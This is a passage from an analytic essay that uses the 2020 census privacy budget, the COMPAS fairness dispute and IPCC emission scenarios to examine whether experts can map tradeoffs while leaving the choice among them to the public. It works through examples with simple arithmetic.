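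The Bureau's strongest defense was that the census already contained larger errors. It estimated that counting mistakes in 2010 made a county's population uncertain by an average of 960 people, while the April 2021 settings added an average error of 5. This is convincing for counties. For blocks, counting mistakes averaged 6 people and the added error averaged 3. If the two errors are independent, the noise raises the average error modestly, from 6 to about 7, but a user who believed that block counts were exact would think it had risen from 0 to 3.

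Alabama sued the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, and several of the outside analyses became evidence in the case. The district court ruled for the government on procedural grounds and did not decide the technical questions. The case ended in September 2021. Privacy experts had filed a brief explaining why differential privacy was the right response to reconstruction attacks, but they did not defend the Bureau's version of it.

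Experts in the method wanted to see the noisy figures from before post-processing to judge their accuracy and the protection they gave. Some lawyers feared that a second set of numbers, with fractional and negative population counts, would confuse redistricting. The Bureau worried that some of the unpublished figures could reveal sensitive facts, such as the racial makeup of a particular prison. Without the noisy figures, the people best able to interpret the privacy budget couldn't vouch for it. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of redistricting, describes the system's overall privacy guarantees as poorly understood, and its researchers built a simpler version to study.

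### A ban on noise

In June 2026 the Commerce Department banned the Bureau from adding noise to its statistics. MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) explains that the Bureau can now either publish less detailed tables or leave some out. A department spokesperson said indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the data, but gave no examples when asked. Abowd, who has left the Bureau, said it would have to completely redesign its plans for the 2030 redistricting data. Asked whether some political mapmakers would find the coarser data unusable, he replied, "I'm pretty sure most would."

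Without noise, ε no longer measures anything useful. Abowd and Schmutte note that a method with no randomness can satisfy differential privacy only if it publishes nothing or always publishes the same thing. The Bureau can still protect people by publishing fewer and coarser tables, but it can't state the remaining risk as a budget, and a set of exact tables may still allow some reconstruction. People in small places will probably lose the most, because the Bureau may not be able to publish anything detailed about a county with a few hundred residents. Bureau officials conceded in August that the rule would make it impossible to publish some data, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026).

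The ban followed a campaign by conservative groups. Talking Points Memo's *Right-Wing Groups Just Got a Big Win on the Census* reports that they believe the privacy methods help Democrats when congressional seats are divided among the states and when districts are redrawn. The claim about dividing seats is wrong, since the Bureau added no noise to the state populations that determine how many seats each state gets.

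The department didn't ask for public or expert comment, and the ban doesn't appear to have gone through the committee that set the 2020 budget. In late July the Bureau changed that committee's charter. Talking Points Memo's *Census Quietly Changes Charter for Key Policy Committee* reports that a political appointee now co-chairs the committee, that other appointees have joined it, and that the charter no longer requires the Bureau to reject political influence. A former staff member expects career scientists to censor what they present to the committee.

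One can fairly argue that elected governments should have more say over such a choice than a committee of officials. The 2020 committee answered to few people outside the Bureau, and its critics had reason to complain about how it explained its decisions. But besides changing who made the choice, the 2026 order removed every option that used noise, with no public comparison of what each would give up. A new administration could revoke the order before 2030, though by then the Bureau will have made many of its preparations.

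## Fairness and accuracy in predicting reoffending

Fairness is a hard test for the proposed division of labor because it has many conflicting definitions, whereas people arguing over the 2020 census could refer to one exact definition of privacy. In *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), the University of Pennsylvania computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth proposed that division for fairness. Researchers would trace the frontier between a model's accuracy and its fairness, and society would choose a point on it.

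In a passage reproduced in course notes from the University of Washington, Kearns and Roth write that there is "simply no escaping the Pareto frontier." Any way of making decisions, including a human judge's, is either off the frontier and could be improved at no loss, or on it and already strikes some balance between errors and unfairness, even if no one has computed the frontier. Besides the choice of a point on the frontier, they leave people to choose the notion of fairness and the groups it should protect. In getAbstract's interview *When You Talk to People About Fairness, the Conversation Immediately Becomes Political*, Kearns says the stakeholders in each application should settle those two questions, rather than society at large.

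### Two readings of one score

The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a tool sold by Northpointe. It rates criminal defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, using a questionnaire that most of them answer when they enter jail. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

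In 2016 the news organization ProPublica obtained the county's scores through a public records request and matched them with criminal records from the following two years. This table uses numbers from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which counts both medium and high scores as "higher risk."

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
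| Share with a new arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Labeled higher risk, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Labeled low risk, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those labeled higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. It correctly reported that Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labeled higher risk, while white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than Black ones to have been labeled low risk. Northpointe replied, also correctly, that a score meant about the same thing for both groups, which the last row supports.

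A short formula explains how this can happen. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of reoffenders the tool misses, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders it flags. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula comes from counting. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people reoffend, and a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.3. The tool flags 350 of the 500 reoffenders. Those 350 make up 60% of everyone it flags, so it must also flag about 233 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.47. In a second group of 1,000, only 300 reoffend. With the same PPV and FNR, the tool flags 210 of them and 140 of the other 700, a false positive rate of 0.20.

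The label is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to be flagged in one group as in the other. If the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool that catches any reoffenders can't equalize all three measures. In *Ethical Algorithm Design*, Kearns and Roth accept that several statistical definitions of fairness are incompatible with one another, and they expect the study of fairness to be messier than the study of privacy for that reason.

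### A frontier for each definition

Suppose a county with these two groups is deciding whether to use the tool as it is or to close the gap in false positives crudely, by randomly clearing four in seven of the flagged people in the higher-rate group.

| | Use the tool as it is | Clear some flagged people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both groups together | 69% | 66% |
| False positive rate, higher-rate group | 47% | 20% |
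| False positive rate, lower-rate group | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate, higher-rate group | 30% | 70% |
| False negative rate, lower-rate group | 30% | 30% |

If fairness means equal false positive rates, both options are on the frontier, and the county has to decide whether removing a 27-point gap is worth losing 3 points of accuracy. If it means equal false negative rates, the unaltered tool is more accurate and fairer, so a mapper using that definition would delete the other option before the county saw it. The mapper would also delete that option if fairness means that the label is equally reliable, because 60% of flagged people reoffend in every case, which makes the two options equally fair and leaves the unaltered tool more accurate.

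The definition of fairness therefore determines which tradeoffs people can choose among, so it has to be chosen first. Defendants have an obvious interest in avoiding false positives, whereas people who fear becoming victims may care more about false negatives. Each definition also contains assumptions that are easy to miss. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) gives the example of requiring equal loan approval rates for men and women who would repay. This requirement treats a loan as equally valuable to everyone and ignores what happens to people who can't repay. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) notes that different theories of justice lead to different fairness measures.

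The choice of groups matters just as much. In Broward County, Northpointe's claim that a score meant the same for everyone was roughly true by race but not by sex. Among people rated high risk, 61.2% of men and 47.5% of women reoffended within two years. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, which the county didn't use. Kearns warns in Carnegie Council's *Designing an Ethical Algorithm, with Michael Kearns* (2019) that a model trained to avoid racial discrimination may regain accuracy by discriminating on gender, because its training didn't rule that out. He adds that a fairly small number of people who understand these issues choose the definitions and the groups, and that it would be valuable to know whether society agrees with them.

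### Early estimates of the cost

*Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) uses the Broward data to compare the detention rule that prevents the most violent crime with rules that detain the same number of defendants but also meet a fairness definition. Requiring equal false positive rates raised estimated violent crime by released defendants by 7%, and requiring equal detention rates raised it by 9%. Crime rises because either requirement means releasing some higher-risk Black defendants and detaining lower-risk white defendants in their place.

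Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani reached a very different result in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness–accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2021). They studied programs in education, mental health, criminal justice and housing safety that used predictions to allocate a limited number of places. Adjusting the selections after the models were trained made the programs much fairer with almost no loss of accuracy.

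The two results are compatible. The 2017 study was about whom to detain, the 2021 study was about whom to give scarce help, and they used different definitions of fairness. A program that can serve 500 people out of many thousands often has many candidates with nearly the same predicted need, so swapping some of them probably reduces accuracy only slightly. Neither result shows how steep the tradeoff is in general, and a committee that relied on the wrong one could easily give up too much fairness or too much safety.

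### The frontier over every possible rule

Estimates like these depend on the method used, and a better method might move the curve. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) removes this dependence for yes-or-no decisions. It proves that, among all possible rules using the same information about people, each rule on the frontier ranks people by their predicted chance of success and applies a cutoff to each group. The position of the frontier depends only on how those chances are spread within each group, what the decision maker wants, and the fairness measure. Someone mapping the frontier can find it by testing every pair of cutoffs, without needing an accurate prediction for each person.

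This is close to the mapper's job in the proposal, since a county could compare its existing tool with the best one possible using the same information. But some of the cutoffs go in the wrong direction. In one of Wilms and Heitz's examples, a positive decision gives both the person and the decision maker +1 if it is right for the person. Otherwise, the person gets −1 and the decision maker gets −0.5. They compare this to a medical treatment that can save patients who have a disease but cause severe side effects in those who don't. Fairness here means that the two groups get the same average benefit.

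Suppose one group gets more benefit than the other, and the decision maker closes the gap by withholding treatment from some of its members. Refusing a patient with a 90% chance of having the disease lowers the group's expected benefit by 0.8 and the decision maker's expected utility by 0.85. Refusing a patient with a 60% chance lowers them by 0.2 and 0.4, so the decision maker loses about twice as much for each unit of benefit removed. The decision maker therefore loses less by closing the gap with refusals of the patients who need treatment more. In Wilms and Heitz's example, most of the frontier consists of rules that prefer the less promising candidates in one group. No other rule dominates these, yet few people would defend them, which supports Wang's caution that an undominated option can still be absurd.

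Wilms and Heitz ran an existing fairness algorithm on US census income data without giving it each person's group. The algorithm still produced something close to group-specific cutoffs by using other facts about the people. If the law forbids separate cutoffs, it is unclear whether it also forbids an algorithm that produces them without being instructed to. Their theorem also handles only one fairness score at a time, which limits its use for COMPAS. ProPublica objected to both unequal false positive rates and unequal false negative rates, and a chart with a single fairness axis can't show both.

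### Stakeholders at the chart

*A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs* (Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues, 2022) works through a loan example, based on real German credit data, to show how people might use such a chart. The stakeholders in the example are imagined, and they have to agree on five value questions before they see any options.

The bank's stated goal is profit. It earns 10% interest on a repaid loan and loses the whole loan on a default, so a loan is profitable on average only if the applicant has at least a 91% chance of repaying. Representatives of the applicants then score how much each outcome helps or harms an applicant: +10 for getting a loan and repaying it, −5 for getting one and defaulting, −1 for a refusal to someone who would have repaid, and 0 for a refusal to someone who wouldn't have. They decide to compare men with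 women, to count only applicants who would repay, and to judge each lending rule by the average benefit to whichever sex does worse. Judging rules this way avoids the temptation to make the groups equal by harming the better-off one.

A program then tests 40,804 combinations of cutoffs and plots the results. Most points on the frontier lose the bank money, so the stakeholders look at the few that don't. Hertweck and colleagues suggest that the stakeholders might settle on one of three neighboring points, because the next step toward higher profit would leave applicants much worse off for a small gain to the bank. The same kind of bend in a tradeoff curve helped the lung committee agree on a weight for distance.

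The order of the steps is better than in most of the AI cases, because the value questions come first and everyone can see the answers. But people can agree on the answers without understanding them. Once the representatives decided to count only applicants who would repay, the −5 for a default no longer affected the fairness score, so the chart stopped showing the harm to people who get loans they can't repay. On the representatives' own numbers, an applicant with less than about a 31% chance of repaying is better off without the loan. Yet the fairness score is highest when everyone who would repay gets a loan, and since no bank can tell exactly who they are, that means lending to almost everybody. Showing the representatives a few individual applicants at each point on the curve would probably reveal this faster than showing them the curve itself.

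Stakeholders may not agree on one score. In interviews about the lending platform Kiva, reported in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026), participants said that different people would need different indicators of fairness. One said that a loan could go well for the borrower and still seem unfair to the lender if the borrower never repaid it. Hertweck and colleagues acknowledge that they only sketch how to find out what people value, and that no theory guides the final choice among tradeoffs.

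### Arrests in place of crimes

The COMPAS dispute was about how to distribute errors, but both sides counted errors against the same arrest records. Following Northpointe's guide, ProPublica defined reoffending as a new arrest within two years. ProPublica left out traffic tickets, some minor violations, and arrests for missing a court date. Police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime, and they watch some neighborhoods much more closely than others. Kearns and Roth use this as a standard example of a measure that doesn't match what people care about, since heavier policing of Black citizens can raise their arrest rates even if their behavior is no different.

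The effect on a frontier can be severe. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each contain 400 who commit a new crime, and police arrest 300 of them in one group and 200 in the other. A perfect detector of crime would flag exactly the 400 offenders in each group, while a perfect detector of arrests would flag only the 300 and the 200 who were arrested.

| | Detector of crime | Detector of arrests |
|---|---|---|
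| Flagged in the heavily policed group | 400 | 300 |
| Flagged in the lightly policed group | 400 | 200 |
| Apparent false positive rate, heavily policed | 14% | 0% |
| Apparent false positive rate, lightly policed | 25% | 0% |
| Apparent accuracy | 85% | 100% |

Judged by arrests, the second tool is perfectly accurate and perfectly fair by every definition discussed so far. Yet it flags one group 50% more often than the other, even though both behave the same way. The first tool is right about everybody, but it looks worse on both accuracy and fairness, and even seems biased against the group that police watch less. Choosing a different point on the tradeoff curve couldn't correct this, because both axes are measured using arrests instead of actual reoffending. More arrest data wouldn't help, and acting on the predictions can make the error worse. Kearns describes how a police force that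 sends more officers to places with many past arrests will make more arrests there, which appear to confirm the forecast.

The two-year period doesn't suit the decision well either. A judge deciding on release before trial wants to know what the defendant will do before the trial and whether he will turn up for it. COMPAS gave a separate score for failing to appear, which ProPublica didn't analyze.

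*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that an error in assembling the data had inflated the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it hardly changes the false positive and false negative rates, because each is a share within one group, either people with a new arrest or people without one. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but the higher-risk label looks less reliable than either side's figures suggested. If the overall error rates stay as ProPublica reported them, the formula puts the share of higher-risk defendants with a new arrest at about 52%, compared with the published 61%.

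### Choices other than jail

For release before trial, the usual options are to detain a defendant or let him go, and the frontier shows the best ways to divide people between the two. It leaves out other choices a judge might make, such as release under supervision or with help like drug treatment or a ride to court.

Suppose a tool flags 100 defendants, 40 of whom would each commit one crime if released without conditions. Detaining all 100 prevents 40 crimes but needlessly jails 60 people. Detaining a random half prevents about 20 crimes and needlessly jails about 30 people. If supervision and support stopped half the crimes, releasing all 100 under those conditions would also prevent 20 crimes, without jailing anyone. Judged only by crime and needless detention, this would be better than detaining half. Supervision has its own burdens and may prevent far fewer crimes, but people can't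 weigh it against detention unless the analysis includes it.

Changing the options also changes the consequences of an error. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, describes a system for offering rental assistance that he and his colleagues built with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When such a system wrongly flags someone, a tenant who would have managed anyway is offered help. That wastes some money but does far less harm than a week in jail, so a fairness definition built around false positives would make much less sense there. If a county used its risk scores to decide whom to help, people might well argue about who was missing from the list rather than who was on it. Northpointe's guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in people with medium and high scores, so the same label could lead to closer attention in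 one office and jail in another.

### The case for drawing it anyway

Defenders of frontiers have a good reply to much of this, which is that a frontier can rule out some models even when people disagree about which point on it to choose. Kearns and Roth call any model off the frontier "bad" because someone could improve its fairness or accuracy without worsening the other. Wilms and Heitz point to a legal use, since one question in a discrimination lawsuit is whether the decision maker could have reached the same goal with less inequality, and a frontier shows this directly. ProPublica studied one tool, so its analysis couldn't show whether another would have done better on both ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's.

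As the two-option example shows, a tool can be dominated under one definition of fairness and not under another. A mapper should therefore draw a frontier for each definition that somebody seriously defends, and discard only the tools that are dominated on all of them. This takes little extra work, because every chart uses the same test results. In Broward County, it might have shown that some options weren't worth debating, though it wouldn't have settled whether the county should have used COMPAS.

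The other reply is that drawing a frontier makes disagreements explicit. Roth says the tradeoffs exist whether or not you consult a scientist, but consulting one lets you decide "with your eyes open." Hertweck and colleagues add that someone who skips the value questions still answers them, without noticing. A judge has a false positive rate even without knowing the term, and so does a group of loan officers. Kearns says that defining fairness precisely enough for a computer often exposes flaws in vague ideas about it. The COMPAS dispute supports this, since ProPublica published its counts and anyone could check what each side was measuring.

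Kearns and Roth overstate when they say that choosing a model on the frontier commits its owner to a numerical weighting of error against unfairness. Version C in the opening example of five models was on the frontier, but no weighting would have selected it. People can also choose an option for reasons they wouldn't turn into a fixed weighting, such as a belief that no innocent person should spend more than a few days in jail.

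Precision can have drawbacks, as Kearns acknowledges. Legislators often leave a law imprecise on purpose so that judges and juries can deal with cases nobody foresaw, and he thinks computer scientists are wrong to want everything specified in advance. A judge can read a risk score and still release a defendant who has just found a job or has a sick child at home. If the county made its chosen point a binding cutoff, decisions would be more consistent, but the judge could no longer make that exception.

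## Climate policy pathways and the IPCC

A climate pathway describes what the whole world's energy, farming and industry would do until 2100. Nobody can choose one and apply it the next day, as a county can with a cutoff for a risk score, because each government controls only its own part. Even so, some scholars of climate policy want scientists to act as mapmakers and politicians as navigators.

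The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, sets out the options for climate policy. Governments nominate its experts, comment on their drafts and approve the final reports. Its Working Group III assesses ways to cut greenhouse gas emissions or remove the gases from the air. The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but neutral, and tries never to prescribe a policy.

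### How the scenarios are made

Working Group III relies mainly on *integrated assessment models*, which link a simplified climate to a simplified world economy. Nappo (2026), in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble*, explains how modelers use them. A team starts with a story about how the world might develop and turns it into figures for population, economic growth and so on. It then sets a limit on warming, and the model computes the cheapest way to stay within it. Models that plan the whole century at once solve something like

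minimize Σ<sub>t</sub> cost<sub>t</sub>(x) / (1 + r)<sup>t</sup> subject to warming(x) ≤ T,

where x is a pathway, cost<sub>t</sub>(x) is what it costs in year t, T is the limit on warming, and r is the discount rate, which makes later costs count for less.

The discount rate can determine whether a model's pathway cuts emissions now or removes carbon later. Suppose it costs $100 to avoid emitting a ton of carbon dioxide today, and in 35 years a new technology could remove a ton from the air for $200. At a discount rate of 5%, the later $200 counts as $36, so the pathway removes the carbon later. At 1%, it counts as $141, so the pathway cuts emissions now. The two options cost the same at a rate of about 2%. In many scenarios the later technology is bioenergy with carbon capture, which means growing plants that take in carbon dioxide, burning them for energy, and storing the gas underground.

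The IPCC used to commission its scenarios, including forty for a 2000 report that were designed to cover a wide range of futures. At a 2005 workshop, critics objected that both creating and assessing scenarios gave the IPCC a potential conflict of interest, especially with so many modelers working on its reports. The IPCC now issues an open call and assesses the scenarios that research teams submit. For the sixth assessment, whose Working Group III report came out in 2022, teams submitted more than 2,000 global scenarios. Nearly 1,700 passed a check for necessary figures and consistency with the historical record.

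The scenarios in this collection don't form a frontier, because each is the cheapest route one model computes for one story and one limit, and Working Group III doesn't discard dominated scenarios or search for missing ones. Two scenarios may differ in cost only because their models differ. About two dozen families of models took part, some contributing far more scenarios than others, and a team that submits 200 scenarios counts 200 times in an unweighted average. Nappo therefore warns against reading the average scenario as the most probable one.

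### Mapmakers and navigators

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch, who studies the ethics of scientific assessments, set out the mapmaker model after Edenhofer had co-chaired the IPCC's Working Group III. *Cartography of pathways* (Edenhofer and Kowarsch, 2015) proposes that researchers, together with the people a policy affects, chart several pathways and their consequences, and that policymakers choose among them. "All the relevant options have to be put on the table," Edenhofer says in *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments* (2015), an announcement from MCC, the research institute where both worked.

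They reject the idea that scientists should recommend the best policy. They also reject a more modest arrangement in which politicians set the goals and neutral experts find the best means. Their objection comes from the philosopher John Dewey, who held that we can't judge a goal properly until we know the consequences of pursuing it. The means may harm other things we value, and learning this may be a good reason to change the goal.

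Their example is the goal of keeping warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible. Suppose governments tax carbon and subsidize renewable energy, and the cheapest way to meet the goal uses a lot of bioenergy. Growing the plants takes land, so farmers may clear forests, which releases carbon, and food prices may rise. People who started out concerned with warming and cost now have to consider food as well.

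| Pathway | Warming | Cost, share of income | Rise in food prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of bioenergy | 2.0°C | 2% | 30% |
| Little bioenergy | 2.0°C | 3% | 5% |
| Slower cuts | 2.3°C | 1% | 5% |

If the map shows only warming and cost, a mapper would delete the pathway with little bioenergy as dominated, since the first pathway limits warming just as well for less money. If the map also shows food prices, that pathway returns to the frontier because food prices are lower on it. Someone who sees all three columns might choose it, or might prefer 2.3°C to either way of reaching 2.0°C.

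Edenhofer and Kowarsch want a repeating process. Researchers and stakeholders define the problem, researchers explore the pathways and their side effects, the public debates them, and politicians decide. Researchers later check what the policy did and begin again. This requires more of those who compute the tradeoffs than the alignment proposal usually does. If a laboratory computes a frontier once, on axes it chose beforehand, people have no way to say that seeing the tradeoffs has changed what they care about.

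They also see that no one can map everything, and that whoever picks the pathways to study has a great deal of influence. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power." They propose involving policymakers and other stakeholders in picking the pathways, and covering the values that people dispute. They think Working Group III already worked this way to some extent. In 2011 the IPCC compared rival accounts of the future of bioenergy, and in 2014 Working Group III compared several levels of ambition instead of recommending one. They also expect resistance, because many governments would rather not have their policies evaluated.

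### Handing the judgment over

Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that science is never free of values. The best-known argument for this in the philosophy of science is about *inductive risk*, the risk of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argues that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, scientists who accept or reject one must decide when the evidence is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we should want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

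If Rudner is right, the mapper makes a value judgment with every figure on the map. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argues that scientists can avoid this. Instead of accepting or rejecting hypotheses, they should assign probabilities and let other people decide how to act. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. How serious a mistake about the batch would be depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis that the batch is clean doesn't specify which.

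Suppose tests make it 99% likely that the batch is clean, and count the benefit of using a clean batch as 1. Using it is worthwhile if

0.99 × 1 > 0.01 × harm,

which means that the harm from a contaminated batch must be less than 99. A vet who puts the harm to monkeys at 50 should use the batch, and a doctor who puts the harm to children at 1,000 should throw it away. The scientist gives both of them the same number, and they supply the values. This is the proposed division of labor on a very small scale.

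Rudner had anticipated the reply. He wrote that concluding the probability is 99% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 99%, so the scientist still has to decide whether the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. One can answer that being 99% confident isn't the same as accepting a claim about one's confidence. That seems right for private beliefs, but an adviser has to publish a figure, and someone must decide that it is good enough to publish. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees that Rudner's critics had a point but revives his conclusion for advisers, partly by distinguishing private from public decisions.

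The IPCC attaches confidence levels to its findings, which is close to what Jeffrey recommends. *Science for transformative change* (2024), based on interviews with 18 IPCC experts, shows how these levels can be set. One expert said that if a colleague is unhappy with a statement, "we have to reduce the confidence level." Another valued the levels because they help when some scientists want strong wording and others want it softer. This is a sensible way to reach agreement, but a minister who reads "medium confidence" can't tell whether the evidence is thin or the scientists disagreed about it.

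The best defense of leaving the judgment to others probably comes from the philosopher Gregor Betz, who argued in 2013 that scientists can hedge a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it. We treat many ordinary claims as settled without weighing the consequences of being wrong, and we can treat a sufficiently hedged scientific claim the same way. For example, the IPCC's sixth assessment reports that emissions peak before 2025 "in global modelled pathways" that have a better than even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. This claim is about the scenarios in the collection, so anyone with the database can check it.

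The IPCC's hedged statement doesn't answer the question a minister is likely to ask, which is whether a peak in emissions in 2028 would put 1.5°C out of reach. In *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets* (2022), Mathias Frisch argues that this kind of hedging breaks a reasonable ethical rule, the *no-passing-the-buck principle*, that scientists ought to give their judgment when they can and public debate needs it. The minister still makes the choice under this rule. A scientist can give the hedged statement and then say separately what she thinks, and the minister can ignore the second part.

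Another objection is that scientists can't hand over all their judgments even if they want to. Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown argued in 2017 that politicians can't make all the choices about models, categories and summaries, because there are too many and they come too early in the work. *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a thesis on Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model, likewise attributes the problem to complexity and the value judgment in each decision. A model with 20 choices and two defensible settings for each would have more than a million combinations, which no politician could compare even if a computer could run them all.

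Some of these choices determine what kind of number appears on the map. Suppose one pathway is certain to cost 3% of income, while another has a 99% chance of costing 1% and a 1% chance of wiping out all income. The second looks better on a chart of average costs because its average is about 2%. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, discusses how climate economists should represent possible catastrophes, and notes that some of them, especially Martin Weitzman, think avoiding catastrophe should shape the whole analysis. Politicians who see only the averages wouldn't know that there was a decision to make about the risk of catastrophe.

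Summarizing the scenarios raises the same difficulty. Working Group III picked five of its 1,700 scenarios to illustrate different ways of limiting warming, and two more to show moderate action and current policies for comparison. It also decided which patterns in the database counted as findings. It notes that most scenarios meeting the goals of the 2015 Paris Agreement need carbon capture and storage, which suggests that the technology deserves more research. Most scenarios also use carbon prices or limits on total emissions, but the working group doesn't stress this, because modelers use them as stand-ins for whatever mix of policies works best. Treating the two patterns differently is reasonable, but it required the working group's judgment.

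These objections show that scientists can't map policy options without making some value judgments, but not that they are entitled to make the rest, including the choice among those options. A team that has to choose a discount rate can still run its model at 1% and 5% and publish both results, which lets policymakers make a judgment that could easily change the answer. For the thousands of smaller choices, Rudner's advice that scientists be precise about their value judgments still seems right, since a scientist who makes them without noticing is no more objective.

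### Futures that few teams modeled

The open call was meant to keep the IPCC from deciding which scenarios deserved attention, but it left that decision to the modeling teams. Many teams start from one of five standard storylines, which range from growing global cooperation to severe rivalry between regions. In the sixth assessment, about 90% of the scenarios used the "middle-of-the-road" storyline, and very few assumed regional rivalry or rapid development powered by fossil fuels.

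The population assumptions are similarly narrow. The middle half of the scenarios cluster around slightly more than 9 billion people in 2100, while the United Nations' 2019 median projection was nearly 11 billion. More people would need more food and energy, so a pathway that looks affordable for 9 billion people might not be affordable for 11 billion.

Each team probably had good reasons for using the middle storyline. It seems the most plausible, so teams naturally chose it, much as the AI agents working on one alignment failure kept returning to the same kind of method. Nappo adds that models are less likely to find a way to meet a strict limit in a world of conflict or heavy fossil fuel use. A team whose model finds no solution has no scenario to submit.

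Leaving out failed runs can distort the costs too. Suppose ten models can all keep warming to 2°C, at a cost of 1% of income in five of them and 3% in the other five. Only the five lower-cost models can keep warming to 1.5°C, at a cost of 1.8%. The average cost is then 2% for 2°C and 1.8% for 1.5°C, so the stricter limit looks cheaper even though it costs more in every model that can meet it.

Researchers have known about this bias for years, and the sixth assessment tried to correct for it. It scored scenarios by how much their social and technological changes would depart from past transitions. The scores suggested that social and institutional obstacles were harder to overcome than technical or geophysical ones. They are useful, but they don't show what would happen in futures that nobody modeled.

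Nappo thinks the main conclusions hold up despite the gaps. Even in the middle storyline, warming reaches between 2.1°C and 3.9°C without new climate policies, so the case for deep emissions cuts doesn't depend on the more pessimistic ones. The gaps matter more to a government deciding, for example, whether to build nuclear plants that will run for decades. It needs to know whether the plan would still work if trade broke down and its neighbors stopped cooperating, and the collection offers little information about that.

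### Bioenergy as a plan

In the fifth assessment, published in 2014, many pathways to low warming depended on large amounts of bioenergy with carbon capture, which was unproven at anything like that scale. Critics including Oliver Geden and Kevin Anderson accused the modelers of making the targets look achievable while governments failed to cut emissions. Edenhofer and Kowarsch had cited bioenergy as an example of a means that might lead people to reconsider their goal. According to the critics, the goal instead stayed in place because modelers added enough bioenergy to meet it.

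Some scholars go further and argue that by including the technology in its authoritative pathways, the IPCC helped turn it into policy. Since 2015 it has appeared more often in national plans, including scenarios from National Grid in Britain. The timing fits their argument but is fairly weak evidence for it, because a government that had promised to limit warming and was behind on its emissions cuts would have had reason to consider removing carbon whether or not the IPCC had mentioned it.

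A more convincing complaint is that the IPCC leaves out some pathways. Beck and Oomen call it a "corridor-maker" because it narrows debate to the pathways its economic models can produce. Economists who want scenarios without continued growth have made a similar complaint. Nappo replies that the open call for scenarios isn't to blame, since it would accept theirs. Such scenarios are scarce because few models of that kind exist, and building more would take money and people.

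The modelers can also point to the variety of scenarios in the latest collection. Those that meet the strictest limits all cut fossil fuels deeply, but some rely mostly on renewables and others on behavior change or bioenergy with carbon capture. The sixth assessment presents this variety as freedom for policymakers to choose. The IPCC also says it is neutral about the assumptions behind the scenarios and that the scenarios "do not cover all possible futures."

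### Who makes the cuts and who pays

A model that minimizes the world's total cost of cutting emissions puts the cuts wherever they are cheapest. Suppose the world has to cut 100 tons. A poorer region can cut up to 80 tons at $20 a ton, and a richer region can cut as much as necessary at $60 a ton.

| Plan | Poorer region cuts | Richer region cuts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 80 tons ($1,600) | 20 tons ($1,200) | $2,800 |
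| Equal cuts | 50 tons ($1,000) | 50 tons ($3,000) | $4,000 |

Under the cheapest plan, if each region pays for its own cuts, the poorer region pays more than half the bill. If the richer region pays for everything, the total is still $2,800. Both arrangements appear at the same point on a chart of warming against total cost, even though who pays is among the things governments would argue about most. The models also leave out which region caused most of the past emissions.

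The sixth assessment compares two of its illustrative pathways, 1.5-SP and 1.5-Ren, which come from the same model. 1.5-SP meets its warming limit at much lower cost. As Nappo points out, the lower total cost doesn't mean that countries share the burden more fairly. 1.5-SP also assumes a world that is gradually becoming more sustainable, whereas 1.5-Ren uses the middle storyline. A finance minister can't choose the cheaper pathway the way the lung committee chose a weight, because most of the saving depends on how other countries behave.

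Working Group III used about 500 national scenarios to add local detail, but too few covered low-income countries, which often lack the data and models to produce them. Combining the global and national views also takes more than putting them in the same report. Nappo cites a study of biofuels in Brazil, where sugarcane farms, mills and distilleries already provide many jobs. The global models produced much the same recommendations for Brazil as for other regions and gave too little weight to that industry. A model built for Brazil included the industry but left out savings that depend on what the rest of the world does.

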